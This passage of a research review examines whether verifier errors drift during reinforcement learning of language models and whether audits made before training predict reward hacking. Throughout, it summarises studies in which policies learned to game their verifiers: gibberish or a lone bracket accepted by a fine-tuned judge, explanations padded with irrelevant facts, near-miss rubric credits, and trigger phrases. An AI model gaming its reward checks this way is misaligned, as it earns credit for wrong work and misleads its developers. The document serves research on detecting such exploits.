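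A judge that gives scores could supply both kinds of verifier. A strict threshold makes it reject more correct outputs, and a lenient one makes it accept more wrong outputs. J usually peaks between the two, so researchers could choose one threshold on each side of the peak with the same J and train a policy with each. They would need gold labels throughout training, and both easy and hard prompts, since the theory predicts a different answer for each.

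Comparing two thresholds would take many runs. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation across repeated runs was typically 1 to 2 points at moderate error rates. If it is 1.5 points, detecting a 1.4-point gap with 80% probability takes about 18 runs per threshold. Each of their runs needed 64 GPU-hours, so one such comparison would take about 2,300 GPU-hours.

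## Whether error rates move as the policy learns

A plan for allocating labels is based on the error rates the auditor measured, but training may change those rates. In experiments with planted errors, Egashira and colleagues saw the false-positive rate climb close to 100%, while Zhang saw no increase in false positives with ordinary programming tests. A rate can move for several reasons, some of them harmless.

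### Three changes behind one reward curve

Suppose half of a policy's 10,000 outputs answer calculation problems and half are proofs. The verifier accepts every correct output, rejects every wrong calculation and accepts a quarter of the wrong proofs. At the start, 40% of the calculations and 20% of the proofs are correct, so the verifier accepts 4,000 outputs. Later it accepts 5,500. The table shows three ways this could happen.

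| | Start | Policy improves at everything | Policy improves at calculations only | Policy writes wrong proofs that pass more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs accepted | 4,000 | 5,500 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| Outputs correct | 3,000 | 4,750 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 75.0% | 86.4% | 81.8% | 54.5% |
| False-positive rate, all outputs | 14.3% | 14.3% | 18.2% | 35.7% |
| False-positive rate, proofs only | 25% | 25% | 25% | 62.5% |

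The reward curve is the same in all three cases. When the policy improves only at calculations, the overall false-positive rate rises even though the verifier's reliability on each kind of output hasn't changed. The overall rate is an average over the wrong outputs, and proofs now make up 73% of those, up from 57%. A switch to harder prompts can have the same effect.

The last row separates this change of mix from real growth in outputs that fool the verifier. An auditor who labels 50 random proofs at the start will find about 40 wrong ones, of which the verifier accepted 10. If 50 later proofs also include 40 wrong ones and the verifier accepted 25 of those, the increase in the share accepted is 3.7 standard errors.

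The strata should depend on things the policy can't change, such as the topic of the prompt or how often the starting policy solved it. If the auditor instead separated circular proofs from the rest, a policy that exploits the verifier by writing more circular proofs would appear to have changed only the mix of proofs it writes, because the verifier would still accept circular proofs at the same rate.

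### Why the false-positive rate can rise without a new trick

Even on a single prompt, a rising false-positive rate may mean only that training has removed the mistakes the verifier catches. Suppose that out of 100 outputs, 50 are correct, 5 are wrong but accepted, and 45 are wrong and rejected. The false-positive rate is 10%, and 9.1% of accepted outputs are wrong. If training eliminates the rejected outputs and scales up the probabilities of the rest equally, 9.1% of accepted outputs are still wrong. But the false-positive rate rises to 100%, because the verifier accepts every wrong output that remains.

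Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this kind of filtering as their baseline. It is exactly what training to the optimum produces with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. It does not apply to random errors, where the verifier would keep rejecting some wrong outputs and the false-positive rate would stay the same.

Filtering doesn't change the share of accepted outputs that are wrong on any one prompt, but it can change the share pooled across prompts. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of outputs on an easy prompt, of which 5% are wrong, and 10% on a hard prompt, of which half are wrong. With the same number of outputs from each prompt, 10% of all accepted outputs are wrong. Once the policy writes only accepted outputs on both prompts, that share rises to 27.5%. In the small model that Li and colleagues studied, filtering alone would raise the pooled share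 by 5.7 percentage points, so they measure the change on each prompt separately.

### Near misses under a rubric

The best evidence that an ordinary judging model's errors can become more frequent during training comes from research on rubric-based rewards. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention, and a judging model decided which criteria the answer met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

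A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect the reward. In 10.3% of its decisions on the untrained policy's medical answers, the weak judge credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected, compared with 4.8% for the strong judge. The paper calls these false-positive rates, but they are shares of all decisions, so the false-positive rates as this report defines them must be higher.

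Every 25 training steps, the researchers had the policy answer the same 300 test questions. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and computed the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise as the smaller one when they trained on medicine with the weak judge.

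The measure is one minus precision for *new* credits, so it could rise without any increase in errors. If 100 new credits include 39 wrong ones, and later the genuine ones fall from 61 to 21 while the wrong ones stay at 39, the wrong share rises from 39% to 65%. A fall in genuine credits is unlikely to explain the whole increase, however, because the reward from the weak judge kept rising after the panel's reward had levelled off, and the 300 questions never changed. The judge must have been crediting more criteria that the answers did not meet, since it had few wrong rejections left to correct.

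The policy apparently learned to write more of the near misses that the judge had accepted from the start, without needing an elaborate trick. Of 53,447 wrong credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of the criterion, 35% relied on something the judge inferred but the answer did not state, and 29% went to answers that gave something related to what the criterion asked for. These proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, though the weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits.

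Each setting was run only once, and the panel is made up of models that may share the training judges' misconceptions. Its members agree with expert graders about as well as experts agree with one another. Counting only unanimous rejections probably makes the reported shares too low.

The error rate stayed flat under the strong judge, but when the panel compared whole medical answers without the rubric, it preferred the untrained policy's answer on 78.4% of questions. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. In a sample of the rubrics, 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something. Gold labels that follow the rubric would not show this decline, because they omit whatever the rubric omits.

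### Stronger models and later checkpoints

The figures that people most often quote for drift compare different models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, which are the false-positive rates that Gupta and Joshi cite. Nearly all the judges were similarly worse at rejecting wrong solutions from stronger models. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, so the stronger models' errors did not simply come from harder problems.

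Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which is easy to spot, while strong models tend to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent argument. Recall depended more on the difficulty of the problem. Judges often work out their own solution and compare it with the one they are judging, and in 39.1% of wrong rejections on hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake.

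A policy that learns to reason more consistently could become harder to judge in the same way. But Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B come from different companies and differ in size and training data, so the 51-point gap doesn't measure how much one policy changes during a run. Qwen3-32B is also from the same family as the judge, and the judge may be more likely to accept mistakes it would make itself.

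The same caution applies to the finding that rule-based checkers lose recall as models improve. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected answers from four models on four mathematics datasets and labelled them with GPT-4o, which agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). A common checker recognised only 92% of the correct answers from the two strongest models, and a higher share of those from the weaker ones.

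Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only the strong models can solve, whose answers are harder to check. Overall recall would then fall because the mix of answers changes, even if the checker's recall on each type of answer stays the same. Suppose a checker recognises 98% of simple correct answers and 70% of complicated ones. If 5% of a weak model's correct answers are complicated, recall is 96.6%. If 25% of a strong model's correct answers are complicated, recall is 91%. Recall could fall in the same way during training if the policy learns to solve harder problems, and developers could predict the fall by measuring recall on each type beforehand.

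### Runs with labels from start to finish

Huang and colleagues also tracked verifier errors during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with several verifiers, and at each checkpoint they used GPT-4o to judge the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems. Most of the verifiers combined a rule-based checker with a judging model that rechecked the answers the checker rejected.

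| Verifier | Reward compared with GPT-4o's judgment |
|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | stayed close |
| Checker plus an unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter judge | stayed close |
| Checker plus the same judge after fine-tuning on labelled verdicts | parted after about 450 steps |
| Checker plus xVerify, a judge that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning | within 0.004 up to step 550 |

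Fine-tuning had made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers, raising its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62% on correct answers that the checker had rejected. But during training, the policy learned to output a single opening bracket or a long string of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The reward rose sharply while the share of answers that were actually correct collapsed. The same judge failed after about 400 steps on a second mathematics dataset and about 200 on general science.

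The unmodified judge was also vulnerable. When the researchers submitted empty symbols to it directly, it accepted 23.6% of them, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned version. They suspect their policy was too weak to find the fault.

A small gap between the reward and the true score is weaker evidence of stable error rates than it looks. With rewards of 0 and 1,

average reward − share correct = share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected.

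An auditor would see a gap of 0.003 if the verifier wrongly accepted 0.5% of outputs and wrongly rejected 0.2%, but also if it wrongly accepted 5.0% and wrongly rejected 4.7%. The gap would not change if both errors grew by the same amount. It reliably reveals a collapse, but tracking the error rates requires reporting wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, come closest to a full record of verifier errors during training. They rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct, without using a reference answer. They also checked all 25,600 rollouts against the answer key. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. In a second run, of 50 steps on problems that the starting policy mostly failed, the judge's false-positive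 rate (the share of wrong answers it classified as correct) stayed at 9% to 10%.

The two runs also show that the judge's error depends on the mix of tasks. The judge slightly underestimated accuracy on the full set of problems, but on the hard ones its average estimate was 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. The judge and its settings were the same in both runs, so a developer who switched to harder problems halfway through a run would see the gap reverse even if the policy were not exploiting the judge.

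The flat error rates are encouraging, but Agnihotri and Kapoor's runs were short. The judge that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned failed after about 3.7 million rollouts, at 8,192 per step, which is over 140 times as many as in Agnihotri and Kapoor's longer run. Agnihotri and Kapoor also did only one run per setting, and the judge they tested is a product of their own company.

Gupta and Joshi report that two other kinds of verifier lost accuracy during training: a model that scores individual reasoning steps, and rewards based on the policy's own majority vote. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. A learned judge can lose accuracy simply because it was trained on outputs that the policy no longer writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows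 this in a toy problem. Its reward model was accurate on the starting policy's actions, became inaccurate as the policy changed, and recovered after being retrained on newer samples.

The error rates of rule-based checkers can also drift when the checkers test something other than the intended property. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark whose checker tests only the predicted labels. Policies learned to list the labels instead of finding the rule behind them, and the reward diverged from true performance after about 250 steps. Drift can also be helpful, as when policies have learned to put their answers in the box that a checker looks for, which reduces wrong rejections.

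### Which wrong answers spread from prompt to prompt

Li and colleagues offer a reason why some false positives become more common while others disappear. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so rewarding or penalising a wrong answer on one prompt can make it more or less likely on others.

Suppose the policy gives the same wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and the verifier accepts it on a share u of them. Let V be the verifier's overall acceptance rate, assumed equal on all prompts. After subtracting the average reward, the wrong answer earns 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V where the verifier rejects it. If an update on one prompt affects all the others equally, the total push is proportional to

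u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

The wrong answer therefore tends to spread while u is greater than V and to shrink once V is greater. If the acceptance rate starts at 40%, an answer that passes on 60% of prompts would spread at first, then shrink once the acceptance rate rose above 60%. An answer that passes on every prompt would keep spreading. The verifier's false-positive rate does not appear in the formula.

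Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny model that multiplies single digits. The task has only 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. On each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, which didn't change the verifier's false-positive rate, calculated with all wrong answers weighted equally.

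Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each prompt had its own wrong answer. When all 64 prompts shared the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0% after training, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and five ended below 12.8%. The difference was much larger with GRPO, where the share fell by 10 points with separate wrong answers and rose by 66 points with a shared one. Sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference when each prompt had its own copy of the model, so that updates from one prompt could not affect the others.

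The formula gives only a tendency. A real policy does not give a wrong answer equally often on every prompt, and Li and colleagues found other effects about as large as the one the formula describes. With a large enough learning rate, wrong answers spread even if they had passed the verifier on only one prompt.

The idea fits the results from larger models. A judge that accepts an opening bracket will probably do so on many problems, while a wrong program that passes one task's weak tests will usually fail another task's tests. Li and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why Zhang's false positives did not grow. This is still a hypothesis because nobody has measured u for a language model and a real verifier.

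It also affects which faults to repair first. In the multiplication task, Li and colleagues compared removing the one wrong answer that passed on every prompt with removing 64 wrong answers that each passed on one prompt. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, but accuracy was 8 points higher after the first than after the second, or 38 points higher at a larger learning rate.

### What the evidence supports, and what would settle the question

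The evidence for drift is strongest for rewards from a majority vote and for weak or fine-tuned judging models. A strong judge with a rubric and a judge that gives only a verdict each stayed stable in one study, which is too little evidence to assume that other judges will. For answer checkers in mathematics, wrong acceptances seem to stay rare, while recall can rise or fall as the problems and answer formats change. Gupta and Joshi still class drift in checkers with reference answers as a hypothesis, supported mainly by Zhou and colleagues' comparison of models outside training. For programming tests, the main evidence is Zhang's finding of no drift on short problems. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents that carry out long tasks.

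An experiment to settle the question could use mathematics problems with reliable answer keys, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did, but continue for millions of rollouts. The researchers would reward the policy with a judge that cannot see the key, then use the key to label every rollout and have people check a sample of the labels. They would need several runs for each judge, since some exploits appear in only half of the runs. At each checkpoint they would report recall, the false-positive rate and the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, with prompts grouped by how often the starting policy solved them.

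If all three stayed flat within the groups, any change in the overall rates would come from a change in the mix of tasks, and developers could correct for it by reweighting. If the false-positive rate rose but the share of accepted outputs that were wrong did not rise on each prompt, training would only be filtering out the mistakes that the verifier catches. A rise in that share would show that the policy was learning to prefer outputs that fool the verifier.

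The same data could be used to test Li and colleagues' theory directly. Researchers could take each wrong output that the judge accepted early in training, submit it as the answer to a thousand other prompts, and see whether the outputs accepted on the most prompts were the ones that later became more common. Outputs such as an opening bracket or a string of gibberish would need no new labels, because they are wrong on every prompt.

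## Whether a measurement made before training predicts what training does

An audit of an untrained policy's outputs could forecast three things: on which prompts the verifier will reward wrong outputs, how many wrong outputs it will reward, and how much true ability the policy will lose as a result. An audit can predict one of these well without predicting the others. Suppose an audit finds that the tests for 10 of 100 programming tasks accept wrong programs. The wrong programs rewarded during training will probably be for those ten tasks. But whether the policy gets worse at programming depends on whether the habits it learns there carry over to the other 90, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

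### A preregistered experiment with ordinary programming tests

The most careful study of an existing verifier is Zhang's, published in July 2026. Zhang preregistered it, writing down the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data they applied to. The verifier was the test suite of MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. A related project, MBPP+, supplies about 105 automatically generated tests for each of the same tasks.

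Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 MBPP tasks in two arms that differed only in their rewards. The first arm's rewards came from the original tests, and the second arm's came from the extra tests. Each arm had five seeds of 400 steps. Zhang then repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model of similar size. Because the second arm did not also use the original tests, a program could be rewarded for passing the hundred extra tests even if it failed the three original ones. About 1% of that arm's rewards went to such programs.

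The audit took place before any training and needed no human labels. For each task, Zhang drew 16 programs from the untrained model and ran both test suites on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs that fail the extra tests among those that pass the original ones. During training, Zhang counted a rewarded program as a false positive if it failed the extra tests.

The audit predicted well which tasks would produce these false positives. A task's leakiness had a rank correlation of 0.80 (95% interval 0.74 to 0.85) with the share of its rewards that later went to false positives, and controlling for task difficulty barely changed this. On the 77 training tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model.

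The audit's estimate of the false-positive share of accepted programs, pooled over tasks, was also close to the share in training. The estimate was 15.3%, and the share averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no significant trend.

Most of the audit's misses came from its small samples. Training exposed false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean. The median clean-looking task had only 14 passing programs in the audit, and if 5% of a task's passing programs are wrong, a sample of 14 will contain no wrong programs about half the time.

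False positives inflated the training reward. The original tests accepted 58.8% of rollouts in the arm trained on them, 8.37 points more than the extra tests accepted in the other arm. But when Zhang scored both arms with extra tests on 292 held-out tasks, the policies trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead. The one-sided 95% upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

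That bound is less reassuring given that training raised held-out scores by only about two points in either arm. A loss of 0.75 points would be over a third of that gain, and a loss just inside the margin would have been most of it.

The audit also failed to predict which held-out tasks the policies would do worse on. On the tasks it had flagged as leaky, the Qwen policies trained on the original tests ended 1.60 points behind the other arm, but the DeepSeek policies trained the same way ended 1.39 points ahead. Five tasks accounted for 60% of the Qwen gap.

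### How many of the false positives were really wrong

A correct program can fail an extra test. One MBPP task is to find the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected outputs.

Zhang planned to check the labels by hand before the main runs, but two attempts failed. In the first, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests. In the second, evidence overturned the labels of 6 of 20 programs that had been labelled as wrong. Zhang later calculated from figures available at the time that the second check had only about a 1% chance of passing. The revised plan required any future check to have at least an 80% chance of passing if the labelling method was sound.

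Zhang then classified all 2,821 of the Qwen model's false positives under written rules. As the rules improved, the confirmed-wrong share fell from 68.8% to 59.9% and then to 47.6%. Each new rule could only remove programs from the confirmed-wrong group, so the revisions could only weaken the evidence that the original tests reward bad code. The interval around the last figure is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster on a few tasks. The shares for the DeepSeek and Llama models were 45.4% and 62.8%.

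If the extra tests flagged 15% of accepted programs as false positives and 47.6% of those were actually wrong, about 7% of the rewards went to wrong programs. An auditor who trusted the extra tests would have put the original tests' precision at 85% instead of about 93%. The rank correlation of 0.80 counts every program that failed an extra test as a false positive, so part of the correlation may come from faulty extra tests, which reject the same correct programs before and during training.

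### Why the forecast held, and for how long

The untrained models already made the mistakes that the tests later rewarded. Zhang took 11 tasks with persistent false positives and sampled new programs from the untrained models. On nine of those tasks, the programs that passed the original tests showed the characteristic wrong output at least as often as passing programs did after training. An audit of the starting policy is a good forecast when training mostly reinforces mistakes the policy already makes.

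The policy had opportunities to learn from false positives. In about 12% of the Qwen model's groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so the update reinforced only false positives. Zhang preregistered a further test with new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, and the share of these groups did not grow. The DeepSeek runs could probably have revealed a rise of about 3.4 percentage points, but the Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points.

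But even the longer runs were short. Zhang's counts imply that each 400-step run sampled 6,400 rollouts, or 16 per step. With groups of eight, each task came up only about three times, which gives a trick that works on a single task little chance to spread. The result is good evidence about small models at the start of training, but weak evidence about what a large model would do over millions of rollouts.

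### Planted errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied errors that a policy can exploit on every prompt. They used sums of long decimals, which software can check exactly, and introduced one fault at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier. Each run had 500 steps with 256 rollouts each. The table shows how often their 7-billion-parameter OLMo model answered new problems correctly after training.

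| Planted fault | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 2.0% |

The random fault had a false-positive rate of 50% from the start and did the least harm. With the 10% tolerance, the rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. After that, almost every rollout earned the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from. Training can collapse completely even when the starting false-positive rate is very low.

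Training can turn out worse even when the verifier starts with a lower rate of accepting wrong answers. In a further test, Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers than the two-sided one, but the policy trained on it did worse, probably because the reward pushed its answers consistently too high or too low.

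Two other measurements on the untrained model did track the outcome. One is how often the model already produces the trigger. The other, which Egashira and colleagues call the conditional advantage, is

C = average, over outputs containing the trigger, of the advantage a perfect verifier would give them.

C is positive when outputs with the trigger tend to be correct and negative when they tend to be wrong. To test these measures, the researchers sampled 9,216 outputs from the untrained model and picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained 51 policies, each with a different phrase as the trigger.

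| Phrase that earned a reward | Share of untrained outputs | C | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Training collapsed when a phrase was common and associated with wrong answers. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rarer phrases associated with wrong answers tended to disappear, because the genuine rewards for correct answers outweighed the false rewards for the phrase. Phrases associated with correct answers became more common as those answers did, and accuracy levelled off too early.

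The same faulty verifier can be harmless to a different policy. A small Qwen model already tuned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so the false-positive rate stayed at zero and the run looked like one with a perfect verifier. The pattern of delay, plateau and collapse also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model, so it isn't limited to small models. But the researchers knew each trigger because they had planted it, whereas someone auditing a real judging model would have to find the triggers first.

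### Ranking errors on prepared answers

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured verifiers on prepared texts instead of a policy's outputs. Their task concerns access rules, which are programs that allow or block a software agent's action based on ten facts, such as the user's role. The policy must explain a decision in a few sentences. Only 124,416 combinations of facts are possible, so software can work out exactly which facts determined each decision. The true reward depends on how well the facts cited in the explanation match the facts that determined the decision.

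For the audit, the researchers took 60 cases and prepared six explanations of each. One cited the right facts, one cited half of them, one cited all ten, one gave only the decision, one gave the wrong decision, and one cited only irrelevant facts. They computed two quantities for each verifier:

- Selection error is the chance that, of two explanations with different true rewards, the verifier scores the worse one higher. A tie counts as half.
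- The signed gap is the verifier's average score minus the average true reward. It is positive for a verifier that scores too generously.

When outputs are either correct or incorrect and the verifier only accepts or rejects them, selection error is a rescaling of Youden's J, equal to (1 − J)/2.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. The last column shows how far the final true reward was below 0.871, the average for runs trained with the exact reward. Where there are two figures, each is from a different seed.

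| What the verifier rewards or gets wrong | Selection error | Signed gap | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards citing enough facts, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.20, 0.23 |
| Rewards citing the right facts, ignores irrelevant ones | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.18 |
| Misreads each citation 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.19, 0.22 |
| Uses a judging model to read the citations | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.01 |
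| Uses access rules with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.16 |

The verifiers with low selection error did little harm. Among the others, the sign of the gap distinguished two kinds of failure. Policies trained with the two generous verifiers in the first rows learned to pad their explanations with irrelevant facts, while the random misreadings only weakened the training signal. The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did not cause the largest loss. In 137 of the 150 steps, it gave all eight explanations in a group the same score, so the policy hardly changed.

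Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that selection error predicted the type of outcome and reward accuracy did not. Their best examples are the judging model and the verifier with the missing rule. The judging model scored the policy's first explanations well above their true reward, so the researchers expected exploitation, but none occurred. The verifier with the missing rule scored explanations more than 0.3 below their true reward by the end but did no harm. The researchers' audit gives less support to the general claim, because ranking the ten faulty verifiers in their main table by the average distance between score and true reward gives the same order as ranking them by selection error, except for one reversed pair of neighbours.

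Forecasting the size of the loss failed. The researchers fitted

loss ≈ slope × selection error × share of steps that produced an update,

with a slope of 1.81 for generous verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones. They had measured the selection errors for this fit after the runs, so its good match there was not a forecast. When they applied it to a second implementation, it predicted a loss of 0.31 for the verifier in the table's first row, and the actual loss was 0.08. For the verifier that checks only the decision, it predicted 0.39 and the loss was 0.03. The direction held up better. The first-row verifier reduced the true reward in all ten replication runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors.

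The experiments covered only one kind of task, with models of about 4 billion parameters and about 1,200 rollouts per run. Training on nine real access policies produced no measurable damage because the task was too easy. The probe texts also included an explanation that cited every fact, the same exploit the trained models later learned, so the audit was partly a small attack that the researchers designed by hand. Without that explanation, the selection errors of the padded-explanation verifiers would have been much less informative.

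Other studies also find that a better verifier trains a better policy. In *PRIME*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on 2,530 expert-labelled answers to university science and engineering questions. They report that a verifier's accuracy on this set explained over 92% of the variation in the training results. The set included only answers on which one judging model gave inconsistent verdicts, so it doesn't measure a verifier's accuracy on ordinary answers or in the worst case.

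In the rubric experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, agreement with the reference panel, measured before training, also ranked the weak and strong judges correctly. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) measured the performance loss directly on an instruction-following benchmark. Policies trained with two judging models, which were given the correct list of requirements, scored 85.9% and 86.6%, compared with 87.2% for a policy trained with an exact checker. Results like these help a developer choose between verifiers, but they can't rule out an exploit that the test set doesn't contain.

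### Natural and worst-case rates as forecasts

On MBPP, the natural rate predicted the damage from training better than the attack rate did. An attacker who stored the answers to each task's three tests could pass nearly all of them, so an auditor relying on the attack rate would have expected far more damage than occurred. Zhang searched the false positives for deliberate tricks and found none.

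Neither worst-case rates nor the average natural rate distinguishes Egashira and colleagues' runs. An attacker who knows the trigger phrase succeeds every time, whether the policy ends with a true reward of 0.02 or 0.89. The useful measurements were how often one particular exploit occurred naturally and how it related to correctness. This suggests using an attack to find an exploit, then a labelled random sample to measure how often the policy already uses it and whether those outputs tend to be correct.

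If none of 9,216 untrained outputs contains the exploit, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.03% on its frequency. At that rate, a run of 128,000 rollouts could still contain about 40 examples of the exploit before the policy learned anything from them.

Testing a verifier with attacks is more useful than measuring its ordinary accuracy when that accuracy hides a serious fault. The fine-tuned judge of Huang and colleagues looked better than the unmodified one on ordinary answers, but a few empty answers would have exposed its fault. They would also have exposed the same fault in the unmodified judge, though the policy never exploited it there. The test would therefore have shown that a collapse was possible, but not whether it would happen. Rajan's results can't show whether attack rates or natural rates better predict what training does, because Rajan did not train a policy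 on the tasks.

The apparent conflict between the studies mostly comes from differences in the errors and the length of training.

| | Zhang | Egashira and colleagues | Arunkumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier errors | Existing tests | Planted | Mostly planted |
| Where one mistake pays | Usually on one task | On every prompt | On most prompts |
| Rollouts per run | 6,400 | 128,000 | 1,200 |
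| Forecast that held | Which tasks reward false positives | Which triggers cause collapse | Whether the policy loses true reward |
| Forecast that failed | Which held-out tasks suffer | Outcome from the average error rate | Size of the loss |

*Wrong the Same Way* explains Zhang's flat rates by proposing that a mistake tends to spread only if the verifier rewards it on many prompts. The table fits this explanation, although the studies also differ in their models and tasks.

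Forecasts can also start from a policy that has already begun to exploit its verifier. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) started from policies that exploited the verifier in about a quarter of their rollouts. During training, a stronger verifier rechecked some of the accepted outputs and lowered the reward of any exploit it caught. For each planned way of choosing which outputs to recheck, they used about 1,000 prompts to calculate the total advantage that exploits would receive. A negative total means the update makes exploits less likely.

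The sign of that total correctly predicted whether exploits would persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 that the researchers had preregistered. Its size was a poor guide to how common exploits would remain, since one method with a more negative total left them in 47.8% of late rollouts, compared with 31.3% under a simpler method. Li and colleagues did not compare these forecasts with a simple baseline. They cite another paper, *SimHack*, on predicting when exploits will first appear.

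### Testing both rates on the same verifiers

A fair comparison would measure both rates on many natural verifiers before training. One test suite can't represent the rest, since Gupta and Joshi find that a verifier's typical error depends on what it checks and who built it. With ten verifiers, a correlation of 0.8 between an audit and the later loss would have a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.95. With 30, the interval would be about 0.62 to 0.90, which is probably narrow enough to tell a good forecast from a mediocre one.

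For each verifier, researchers would label a random sample of the untrained policy's outputs, then give a fixed attacker a fixed budget to find exploits. They would count how often each exploit occurs in ordinary outputs and compute its conditional advantage. Before training, they would register forecasts of where false positives will occur, how many there will be and how much ability the policy will lose. They would also register a simple baseline forecast, such as "every run improves as much as one with a perfect verifier".

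Researchers would then train with each verifier on several random seeds, for millions of rollouts per run, using tasks that have a reliable check and leaving that check out of the reward. They would have to collect gold labels throughout training, because Moya and colleagues showed that the training record cannot be used to tell when correctness is falling while acceptance rises. Three runs for each of 30 verifiers would take about 330 million rollouts if each run lasted 3.7 million, the number after which the fine-tuned judge failed. Software would therefore have to produce nearly all the labels, with people checking a sample.

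The most informative runs would be those where the attacker had found an exploit that the untrained policy never used. If those policies still didn't exploit the verifier during training, developers could rely mainly on error rates measured on ordinary outputs and repair only the exploits that already appear there. If many of them did learn to exploit it, approving a verifier based on a random sample of untrained outputs would be unsafe, however many labels the sample contained.
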